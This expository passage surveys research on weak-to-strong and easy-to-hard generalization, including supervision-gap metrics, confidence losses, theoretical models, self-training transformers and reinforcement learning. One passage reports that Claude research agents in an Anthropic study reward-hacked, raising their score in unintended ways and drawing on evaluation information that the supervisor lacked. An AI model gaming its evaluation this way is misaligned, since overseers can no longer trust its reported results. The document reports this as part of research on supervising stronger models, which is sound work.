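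PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one of Burns and colleagues' smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 56.6% of test images right. The student was a linear probe on the activations of DINO, a more recent image model that learned without labels. The probe got 60.7% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of 4.1/7.1, or 58%. A probe on a larger DINO model got 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, for a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or 42%. The larger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap, because its accuracy with correct labels was much higher.

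The supervision gap recovered (SGR) uses the student's zero-shot score as its floor, while the PGR uses the supervisor's score. Suppose a supervisor gets 20% right, and the student gets 35% right zero-shot, 30% after training on the supervisor's labels and 60% after training on correct ones. The PGR is 10/40, or 25%, but the SGR is −5/25, or −20%. A positive PGR therefore doesn't show that the labels improved the student. In chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model zero-shot.

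### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modelling. The 22 language datasets covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and the researchers converted them all to questions with two possible answers. In chess, the models had to find the first move of a puzzle. In reward modelling, they predicted which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred.

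| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 20% even across very large gaps in size, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | No clear rise |

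Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but by widely varying margins. In chess, using models of intermediate sizes helped, with each model labelling puzzles for the next larger one. The same approach helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

These models are now old, and later work has reached much higher figures. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used a chat dataset and two small Qwen models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude, working as autonomous research agents, then reached 0.97 in five more days. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain did not carry over to production.

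The agents could submit their methods to an evaluation server for scoring. Computing PGR requires correct labels, so the search used information that the weak supervisor didn't have. Anthropic also reports in a technical write-up that the agents reward-hacked, raising the score in unintended ways. The PGR of 0.97 shows that a student can come very close to its ceiling, but not that weak labels alone are enough to get it there.

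### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning rewards a student for matching its supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which also rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", with the cutoff set so that half of each batch counts as "yes". For the largest students, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stays there.

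Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student leans towards "yes". At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the student towards "yes" even though the supervisor favours "no". Once α passes 0.5, the target always favours the student's answer, though the supervisor can still make the target less confident. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training.

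With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it didn't help on every dataset.

This result fits elicitation well. The supervisor's labels can override the student's answers only early in training, so they may serve mainly to show what the task is. After that, the method reinforces the answers the student already tends to give, which helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor. The method also relies on prior knowledge that about half the correct answers are "yes", although Burns and colleagues found that this mattered in only a few cases.

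### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Agreement between student and supervisor gives a more direct measure of imitation. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that agrees with it on 66 of those 70 and on 14 of its 30 mistakes has 80% agreement and 82% accuracy. This student is more accurate than the supervisor but has copied nearly half of the supervisor's mistakes.

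With plain fine-tuning, the students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors. On the language tasks, students became less accurate as training went on. Stopping at peak accuracy gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, but identifying that peak requires correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising because all the students were trained to match the supervisor, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. On the elicitation account, a larger model already contains a better predictor, so the labels are more likely to lead it to that predictor than to an imitation of the supervisor.

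But a larger model may also find no pattern in a small model's mistakes, and mistakes without a pattern tend to cancel out. If the supervisor mislabels a random 30% of a large group of similar questions, the other 70% of the labels still follow the correct rule. A student that learns the majority pattern will be more accurate than its labels, even without prior knowledge of the subject.

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of label error matters by training student probes on a model's activations for science questions, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When the labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could imitate the supervisor almost exactly and barely improved on it. When the errors were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

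In a more extreme test on the language tasks, every prompt included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying that answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student's knowledge of the tasks was unchanged, but training on the labels no longer elicited it. PGR therefore depends on how hard the supervisor's errors are to imitate as well as on the student's knowledge.

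### How salient the task is

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work best when the task is already salient to the student model. They don't define salience precisely, but several of their tests are relevant to the idea.

One test compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks, using correct labels. Prompts with five examples worked badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models they were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Five labels contain very little information, so this is good evidence that the largest models already had the relevant knowledge.

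They also tried to make a task more salient without labels. Before the reward-modelling experiment, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without labels showing which responses people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained indirect information about what a good response looks like.

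One test combined fine-tuning with probes. On a selection of language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the unchanged model's final activations averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, and the probe was more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. The student's activations apparently contained information about the correct answers that its own answers didn't reflect, but extracting it required correct labels, which a real weak supervisor can't provide.

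### The case for elicitation and the pretraining caveat

Burns and colleagues expected elicitation from the start. They argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. The results with the confidence loss and with five-example prompts support this view. The falling agreement with supervisor errors supports it less strongly, because random errors could produce the same pattern.

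The main caveat in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is that the pretraining text already contained human-level answers. Simple science questions like those in one of the language datasets very likely appeared in that text in some form, for instance on online forums. Future models may have knowledge that no person has written down, which could be harder to elicit. A model that has read a great deal of human writing may also be much better at imitating a human supervisor than the paper's student models were at imitating a small model, which raises the human-simulator problem again.

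The DINO experiment partly addresses the first concern, since those models had seen no category labels in pretraining. Their visual features came from pretraining, but they had to learn from AlexNet's labels which name went with which kind of image.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of pretraining. They took 154 saved versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia and 317 of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, from the start to the end of pretraining. They froze each version and trained a linear classifier on its activations, with labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor, to judge which responses were more helpful or more harmless.

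Students built on early pretraining checkpoints, including Pythia's first 15, failed to beat the supervisor. Students built on later checkpoints did beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off. The architecture and the method of supervision stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from what the model learned in pretraining.

Yao and colleagues also found that a version's linear-probe accuracy predicted how well it learned from weak labels, with an *R*² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. The student was also a linear classifier on the same frozen model, which limits what the correlation shows. Anything that makes the activations easier to classify would help both the probe and the student.

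### Knowledge passed on by the supervisor

A student may also beat its supervisor by adding the supervisor's knowledge to its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this effect from elicitation. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks with the confidence loss.

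For comparison, they fine-tuned each larger model on correct labels. They treated this true-label model as showing everything that elicitation could bring out of the student. They then divided the test questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the true-label model each got them right.

On average, the supervisor was right on 79.2% of questions, the weakly trained student on 82.5% and the true-label model on 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%. At least one of the supervisor and the true-label model was right on 89.2%. The approximate sizes of the four groups follow from these averages:

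| | True-label model right | True-label model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | 76.3% of questions | 2.9% of questions; student right on 42.2% of them |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 10.0% of questions; student right on 71.9% of them | 10.8% of questions |

The student is 71.9% accurate where the supervisor was wrong and the true-label model was right, and Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to elicitation. It is 42.2% accurate where the supervisor was right and the true-label model was wrong, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. These percentages are accuracies within each group, not shares of the total improvement. Weighting them by group size attributes about 7.2 points of the student's overall accuracy to elicitation and about 1.2 to knowledge from the supervisor.

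The 71.9% doesn't have to come from elicitation, although Goel and colleagues say it does. The test with random errors showed that a student can learn a rule from the supervisor's correct labels and apply it where the supervisor was wrong.

The 42.2% is also open to question, because some correct answers in this group could come from chance differences between training runs. Two copies of the same model trained on slightly different data will each get some questions right that the other gets wrong. Training a second model on the true labels would show how many such answers to expect.

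Imitation could also produce most of the 42.2%. When the supervisor and the true-label model disagree on a question with two possible answers, the student must agree with one of them. If it agreed with the true-label model 65% of the time, regardless of which was right, it would score 65% where the true-label model is right and 35% where the supervisor is right. The actual figures are each about seven points higher. So the student may have learned the supervisor's general tendencies, which would raise its accuracy where the supervisor is right and lower it where the supervisor is wrong.

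Goel and colleagues also measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5. Across tasks and model pairs, the student improved more from weak labels when it was less similar to the supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. But the correlation shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation.

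### A theory in which the student knows where to look

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse elicitation mathematically. In their model, an input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and the correct score is a sum of contributions from several tasks:

score(*x*) = *r*₁(θ₁ · *x*) + *r*₂(θ₂ · *x*) + …

Each θ is a direction in the *d*-dimensional space, and each task depends only on how far *x* extends along its own direction. The supervisor has already learned the target task and has an approximate estimate of its direction. The student has only a smaller subspace, of *s* dimensions, that contains the direction. If *s* were 2, for instance, this subspace would be a plane, and the student would only have to find the direction's angle within it.

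Training repeats four steps:

1. The student generates an input, which nearly always lies in the known subspace.
2. The supervisor scores it.
3. The algorithm limits the score *r* to a narrow range around zero and replaces it with *r* × *e*^*r*.
4. Each of the student's neurons turns slightly, in the direction that brings its output more into line with the transformed score.

Let *z* be the overlap between a neuron's direction and the target direction, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. A random direction in the *s*-dimensional subspace has an overlap of about 1/√*s*. For *s* = 128 that is 0.09, compared with 0.03 for a random direction in the full 1,024-dimensional space.

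The transformation in step 3 makes the overlap *z* grow by an amount proportional to *z* at each step. With untransformed scores, the growth is proportional to *z*^(*p*−1), where *p* is a number above 2 that measures how well hidden the task's direction is. For *p* = 4 and a starting overlap of 1/√128, growth proportional to *z*³ is initially 128 times slower than growth proportional to *z*.

Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target neurons come within about 1/√*s* of perfect overlap after a number of labels proportional to *s*^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling *s* therefore requires about eight times as many labels. The input dimension *d* enters only through the logarithmic factors, so quadrupling it with *s* fixed makes hardly any difference. The number of labels grows faster than *s* because inputs occasionally fall outside the subspace, and the proof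 needs smaller training steps to keep them from pushing the neurons in the wrong direction.

In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, neurons that started with enough overlap reached an overlap of about 0.95 after 10,000 weak labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct scores had not finished after 20 million examples. It also turned neurons for a related task towards the target task, so the student lost some of what it already knew. However, ordinary fine-tuning drew its inputs from the full space and didn't transform the scores. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of knowing which part of the space to search, and doesn't suggest that weak labels are better than correct ones.

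The theorem assumes the prior knowledge. The student's target neurons start almost entirely inside the right subspace, and its inputs come almost entirely from there. The theorem therefore describes conditions under which elicitation works, but it can't show that GPT-4, or any other real model, meets them, or that elicitation produced Burns and colleagues' results.

The theorem also doesn't explain how a student beats its supervisor on the target task, because its guarantee there is never tighter than the supervisor's own error. Awano and Suzuki's student improves on its supervisor by also keeping its knowledge of the other tasks. The student still has to learn something from the labels. At a given precision, it takes 1,023 numbers to specify a direction in 1,024 dimensions and 127 to specify one in 128 dimensions, so pretraining has supplied most of the information, but the rest has to come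 from the labels.

### A theory without pretrained knowledge

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that a student can beat its supervisor without any pretraining. The student is a small image network that starts with random weights. Each input contains random noise and two signals that indicate the correct answer. The signals can be both easy, both hard, or one of each.

The supervisor is a linear model, which can't use the hard signals. A hard signal may appear with a plus or a minus sign, and both mean the same answer. A linear model that counts the plus version as evidence for "yes" has to count the minus version as evidence for "no", so it does no better than chance when both signals are hard. It does well on mixed inputs because it can use the easy signal.

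The student learns the hard signals from mixed inputs, which contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal. The student's nonlinear units can respond separately to the plus and minus versions of the hard signal, so the student can learn that both indicate the same answer. It can then answer questions that contain only hard signals.

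In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The supervisor got 85% right, as expected if it guessed on the inputs with only hard signals. With 75 training inputs, the student memorised the labels and did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training but then got worse as it fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline with much larger models.

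Yao and colleagues prove that a student with random starting weights fails even when its labels are correct. This is compatible with Oh and colleagues' apparently opposite result because the two proofs concern different tasks. Yao and colleagues assume that the correct answer has no simple trend that a randomly initialised network could start from, and that the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions. The signals in Oh and colleagues' task are much easier to find.

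So establishing elicitation requires showing both that the student outperforms its supervisor and that it couldn't have learned the task from the labels alone. Yao and colleagues roughly controlled for this in the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks by using early versions of Pythia and OLMo, but Burns and colleagues had no such control for their language tasks.

### What carries over to clean easy labels

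Weak-to-strong training differs from easy-to-hard training mainly in that it includes labels on hard questions, and even poor labels carry some information. If a yes-or-no label is right 60% of the time and its errors are random, it carries about 0.03 bits. Ten thousand such labels carry about 290 bits, which could be more than enough to choose between two predictors that agree on every easy question and so can't be separated by easy labels. A student may therefore succeed in weak-to-strong training because of labels that easy-to-hard training leaves out.

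In other ways, weak labels make the student's task harder. Training on them rewards the student for imitating their errors, and adding more weak labels can make this problem worse. Training on clean labels never rewards a wrong answer to an easy question. The confidence loss is meant to let the student overrule wrong labels, but when the labels are correct, any disagreement is the student's mistake. The large gain from this loss is therefore poor evidence about easy-to-hard generalization.

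Oh and colleagues' mechanism carries over only if some easy questions contain the hard features. In their example, a model trained on clean labels for the mixed inputs would learn the hard signals at least as well as one trained on weak labels for all inputs, because its training set would leave out the mislabelled hard inputs. A model trained on clean labels for inputs with only easy signals would learn nothing about the hard ones. Awano and Suzuki's result similarly depends on having labels for inputs throughout the known subspace. Easy questions might vary along only some of its dimensions, which would leave the rest of the target direction undetermined.

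Burns and colleagues ran a few experiments that connect the two settings. In one, they kept only the 5 to 20% of weak labels in which the supervisor was most confident. These are probably mostly correct labels for the easier questions. Dropping the rest helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. At that accuracy, the uncertain labels seem to have been worth keeping, although dropping them also made the training set much smaller.

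In another experiment, all the labels were correct and only the difficulty of the training questions varied. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, then trained on equal numbers of questions below different cutoffs. Accuracy on the full test generally rose as they allowed harder questions, so training only on easy questions was a disadvantage even without label errors. Large models trained on easy questions still often did well. For small models, accuracy began to fall once the training questions were too hard for them.

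Preliminary results with a different difficulty scale were more favourable to easy labels. The researchers trained students on the 30% of questions that GPT-4 had ranked as easiest, with correct labels, and tested them on harder ones. Accuracy rose more steeply with student size than when students were trained on weak labels. But GPT-4's rankings were noisy, so the easy set may have included some fairly hard questions.

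A direct comparison would involve training copies of one student on equal numbers of labels in four conditions: weak labels on all questions, weak labels on easy questions, correct labels on easy questions, and correct labels on all questions. Testing every copy on hard questions would show how much the weak labels on hard questions help despite their errors, and how much the errors in the weak labels on easy questions lower accuracy. Repeating the experiment with an early pretraining checkpoint would then show how much each result depends on what the student had learned in pretraining.

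## Tests on skills the base model lacks

Elicitation can't explain success on a skill that a model didn't have before training. The surest way to rule out elicitation is to start with random weights, since an untrained network has no skills to elicit.

### Puzzles for networks that start from nothing

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks from scratch on three kinds of puzzle. In the simplest, the network reads a string of bits and has to write, at each position, 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1001 becomes 1110. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings had 40 or 44.

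The researchers compared two designs. A feed-forward network passes its input once through a fixed series of layers. A recurrent network runs the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can repeat the block more times at test time than in training. Both designs got more than 99% of new 32-bit strings right. On 40-bit strings, the recurrent networks got 25 to 35% right with about as many repetitions as in training, and feed-forward networks of the same depth got 22 to 25%. With extra repetitions, the recurrent networks could get more than 90% of the longer strings right. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers never got above 53%.

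When the researchers read out a recurrent network's answer after each repetition, the first bits had settled first, and the later bits followed in order. A longer string needs more steps of the same kind, which the network can carry out by repeating more times, so this is another case of algorithmic alignment.

The approach also worked on mazes. Recurrent networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of the 13-by-13 mazes, and more than 70% with five extra repetitions. Extra repetitions helped only a little on chess puzzles, where the networks were trained on puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on higher-rated ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the ratings may be a weak measure of how much computation a puzzle needs. If a higher-rated puzzle doesn't need more steps of the same kind, we shouldn't expect extra repetitions to help.

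These are fairly short distances beyond the training range. *DART* (2026), which presents a training method for recurrent networks, identifies a key obstacle: wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones.

### Transformers that train on their own answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) got much further with ordinary transformers. Most of its models had 14 million parameters and no pretraining. Each model first trained on correctly labeled problems up to some level of difficulty. It then answered 50,000 slightly harder problems, trained on its own answers as if they were correct, and repeated the process at the next level. It received no correct labels for problems above the starting level.

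| Task | Correct labels up to | Range reached | Which of its own answers the model trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with the digits written in reverse | 16 digits | 100 digits, almost perfect | All |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | More than 120 characters | All |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits, above 98% | Those that weren't suspiciously short |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits, almost perfect | Those that weren't too short and on which four of five models agreed |
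| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Those on which three models agreed |

Reversed addition is easier for a transformer because the model writes the units digit first, so each digit depends only on two input digits and a carry. In ordinary addition, the first digit the model writes can depend on every carry to its right.

Training a model on its own answers is risky because mistakes in one round damage the next. If each round kept only 99% of the previous round's accuracy, the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits would leave 43% of the starting accuracy (0.99⁸⁴). Lee and colleagues call this collapse an error avalanche, and it happened with ordinary addition after a few rounds. Many of the wrong answers were missing digits, so the researchers could remove them without knowing the correct answers, by discarding answers that were shorter than others in the same batch.

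In multiplication, agreement between models was the more effective filter. Five models trained with different random seeds averaged 31% accuracy on products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number. When at least four gave the same answer, it was right 93.3% of the time. There are many ways to get a long product wrong, so models that make mistakes seldom make the same one. But the filter may discard a lot of data. If the models' mistakes were independent, at least four of the five would be right on only about 3.5% of problems.

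Without filtering, the multiplication model got only 13.7% of 6-by-6-digit products right after seven rounds, even though it wrote out its steps. Training on written steps was not enough, as with GPT-3 in Dziri and colleagues' experiment. The multiplication model also needed small increases in difficulty and a way to discard bad answers.

The method requires someone to know which problems are slightly harder and to produce many of them. The model also has to get some of them right before it trains on them, which it couldn't do for multiplication without written steps. A faster schedule reached 10-by-10-digit products in 19 rounds instead of 41, but for addition and copying, the researchers decided how far to go in each round by measuring accuracy on test problems, which requires correct answers to harder problems.

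These experiments show that easy labels can be enough to teach an untrained network a skill, at least when hard problems repeat the steps of easy ones. Pretraining may still speed this up. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters extended reversed addition in fewer rounds than the small model did. But they were also 70 to 200 times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

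### Checking solutions and writing them

It is much harder to be sure that a pretrained model lacks a skill, but researchers can still test which part of solving a problem carries over from easy cases. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared generators, which write solutions, with reward models, which score them. The base models were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. The study used correct solutions to competition problems at levels 1 to 3 of MATH and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard.

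The generator writes many solutions to each question. In majority voting, the most common final answer wins. In weighted voting, each solution's vote is weighted by its reward model score. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions reach the right answer and 30 reach the same wrong one. The wrong answer wins a majority vote. If the reward model gives the correct solutions an average score of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3, the right answer wins the weighted vote by 12 to 9.

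The larger model got 52.5% of 500 test problems right using weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, with weights from a reward model trained only on easy problems. Majority voting over 256 solutions from generators trained on easy problems gave at most 46.0%. The advantage of weighted voting was greater on hard problems, so Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do.

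A reward model that scores solutions step by step should generalize to harder problems better than a generator does. It can check that 3*x* + 9 = 21 implies *x* = 4 in the same way whether the line belongs to a three-step solution or a ten-step one. The generator has to find a route to the answer and take every step correctly. If it takes each step correctly 80% of the time, it completes 51% of three-step solutions but only 11% of ten-step ones. Among 64 attempts at a ten-step problem, however, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is correct, and the reward model only has to identify it.

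But the results don't establish the asymmetry, because majority voting fails more often on hard problems, which gives a useful reward model more mistakes to correct there. A fair test would compare training on easy problems with training on all levels, for both reward models and generators. The generators lost little when trained only on easy problems. With the better of two training sets, the larger generator scored 32.2% overall after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all levels. On hard problems alone, the smaller generator scored 14.9% and 13.7%, respectively.

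Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train the smaller generator by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored solutions more likely. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained with reinforcement learning on all difficulty levels. Nearly all of the gain came on easy problems. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers out of roughly 260.

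Programming gave clearer evidence of transfer to hard problems. The researchers trained a reward model on introductory exercises and used it to pick the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter generator. On 300 interview-level problems, the share solved rose from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%. The reward model may extrapolate a rule about good steps when it scores programs, but it can only pick from what the generator has written, so the generator must already have been able to produce the solution.

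### Longer plans

The tasks in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* require a model to work out the shortest time for a job when some steps can overlap. To mow a lawn, for example, you fetch the mower (5 minutes), check the fuel (5 minutes) while someone else checks the parts (15 minutes), start the engine (5 minutes) and mow (60 minutes). The answer is the total time of the slowest chain of steps that must be done in order, which is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

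The researchers measured complexity by adding the number of steps to the number of links between them. They trained Qwen models on 802 plans with a complexity of 14 or lower and tested them on larger plans as well, using four training methods:

- plain fine-tuning on questions and final answers
- fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model
- fine-tuning on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer
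- reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers

Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on the larger plans, and reinforcement learning did best. This is probably because a label such as "85 minutes" doesn't show how to work out the answer. Plain fine-tuning trains the model to state a number immediately, while the other methods train it to write out its reasoning. Listing the chains, adding up their times and comparing them works the same way for a larger plan. But Qwen models were trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so these methods may only have got them to use a procedure they had already learned.

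### Repeated sampling as a test of prior ability

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem, researchers can let it try many times. They count the problem as solved if at least one of *k* answers is right, and the share of problems solved is called pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 0.92 probability (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 tries. With a success rate of 0.1%, the probability is only 0.23. So 256 failures suggest that the success rate is around 1% or lower, but they don't show that it is zero.

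Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answers. Several of their models had trained on GSM8k and MATH, and their tests included harder competition problems. The trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

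To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt. After training, it can solve only 60 of them, but each with a 70% chance. Its score on a single attempt rises from 4% to 42%, while its score with 256 attempts falls from almost 80% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition exam, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could solve. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two problems. By contrast, fine-tuning on solutions written by a much stronger model raised the score at every number of attempts tested.

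Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble going further. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a 1% success rate, a group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer 7.7% of the time.

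To get around this, Cai and colleagues used 256 samples per problem to find the limits of what a model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond those limits, and followed this with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models' average, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. Two of the three test sets were AIME exams with 30 problems each, so each problem on them is worth 3.3 points.

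This is a counterexample to the idea that a base model's pass@256 sets a ceiling. The teacher supplied solutions to hard problems, so it doesn't show easy labels teaching a hard skill. About 60 solutions could hardly contain all the mathematics behind the gain, so some of the ability may already have been in the base model, at success rates too low for 256 samples to detect.

### Choosing a method and getting better at it

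In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) separated the two effects in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They invented arithmetic problems in which the numbers 0 to 10 have new names, assigned in a random order for each problem. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of operations to a number. In an inversion problem, it has to find the starting number from the result. The model can work forwards or backwards on either kind, but forwards is the natural choice for evaluation and backwards for inversion.

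They fine-tuned the model on problems with two to five steps. One version learned both methods from solutions that used one or the other at random, and other versions learned only one. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on either easy problems (also two to five steps) or hard ones (six to nine). The table shows accuracy on hard problems. The last column gives the supervision gap recovered (SGR), calculated from these figures with the fine-tuned model as the floor.

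| Methods learned and type of problem | Before reinforcement learning | After easy problems | After hard problems | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods, evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% | 83% |
| Both methods, inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% | 8% |
| Backwards only, inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% | −23% |

A model that had learned only to work forwards already got 97.1% of the hard evaluation problems right. So the model that had learned both methods did badly on these problems mainly because it often picked the wrong method. Training on easy problems was enough to teach it which method to pick, and it carried that choice over to hard problems.

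Inversion was different because the model was not yet good at working backwards through six or more steps. Easy problems gave it little practice at this, and training on them made the backwards-only model worse. The model improved only when rewarded for correct answers to hard problems.

This is unusually direct evidence for elicitation, because the researchers knew which methods the model had learned and how well each worked at the harder level. But it comes from one small model and an artificial task, with three training runs per condition. It also doesn't rule out extrapolation by other means. Lee and colleagues' models improved at longer problems without correct labels for them by training on progressively longer ones.

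### Combining known skills

The strongest objection to the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability is that a model can gain a new skill by combining old ones, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They used a string transformation task, which they invented to avoid contamination (the appearance of test material in the pretraining text). In this task, the model predicts what a function does to a piece of text. For instance, if one function reverses a string and another doubles each letter, a model that knows both still has to learn to apply one to the output of the other.

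Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave their model problems with three to five linked parts, where the answer to one part feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those, it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the individual parts. They describe their result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

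The two results may be compatible. If a model almost never solves a three-part problem, the rewards are all zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. Two-part examples could raise its success rate enough for learning to begin. If so, the outcome depends on whether the model occasionally combines the skills correctly before reinforcement learning. Repeated sampling could measure this.

Once a model can link two parts, it can often go further. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems for training and tested models on chains of three:

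| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains could come from extrapolating in length as well as from composition, because a chain of three is longer than a chain of two. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguished the two with the game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They sorted solutions by the structure of the calculation. For example, (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) and 9 − (5 − (3 − 2)) both use four numbers, but the first has two short calculations side by side, while the second nests one inside another.

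After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and structures they hadn't seen. They mastered shallow, balanced structures before deep, lopsided ones. Among solutions of equal depth, those with the nesting on the right remained the most fragile, possibly because the model has to write the left-hand number before working out what to subtract from it. A single pass@*k* score would not show these differences.

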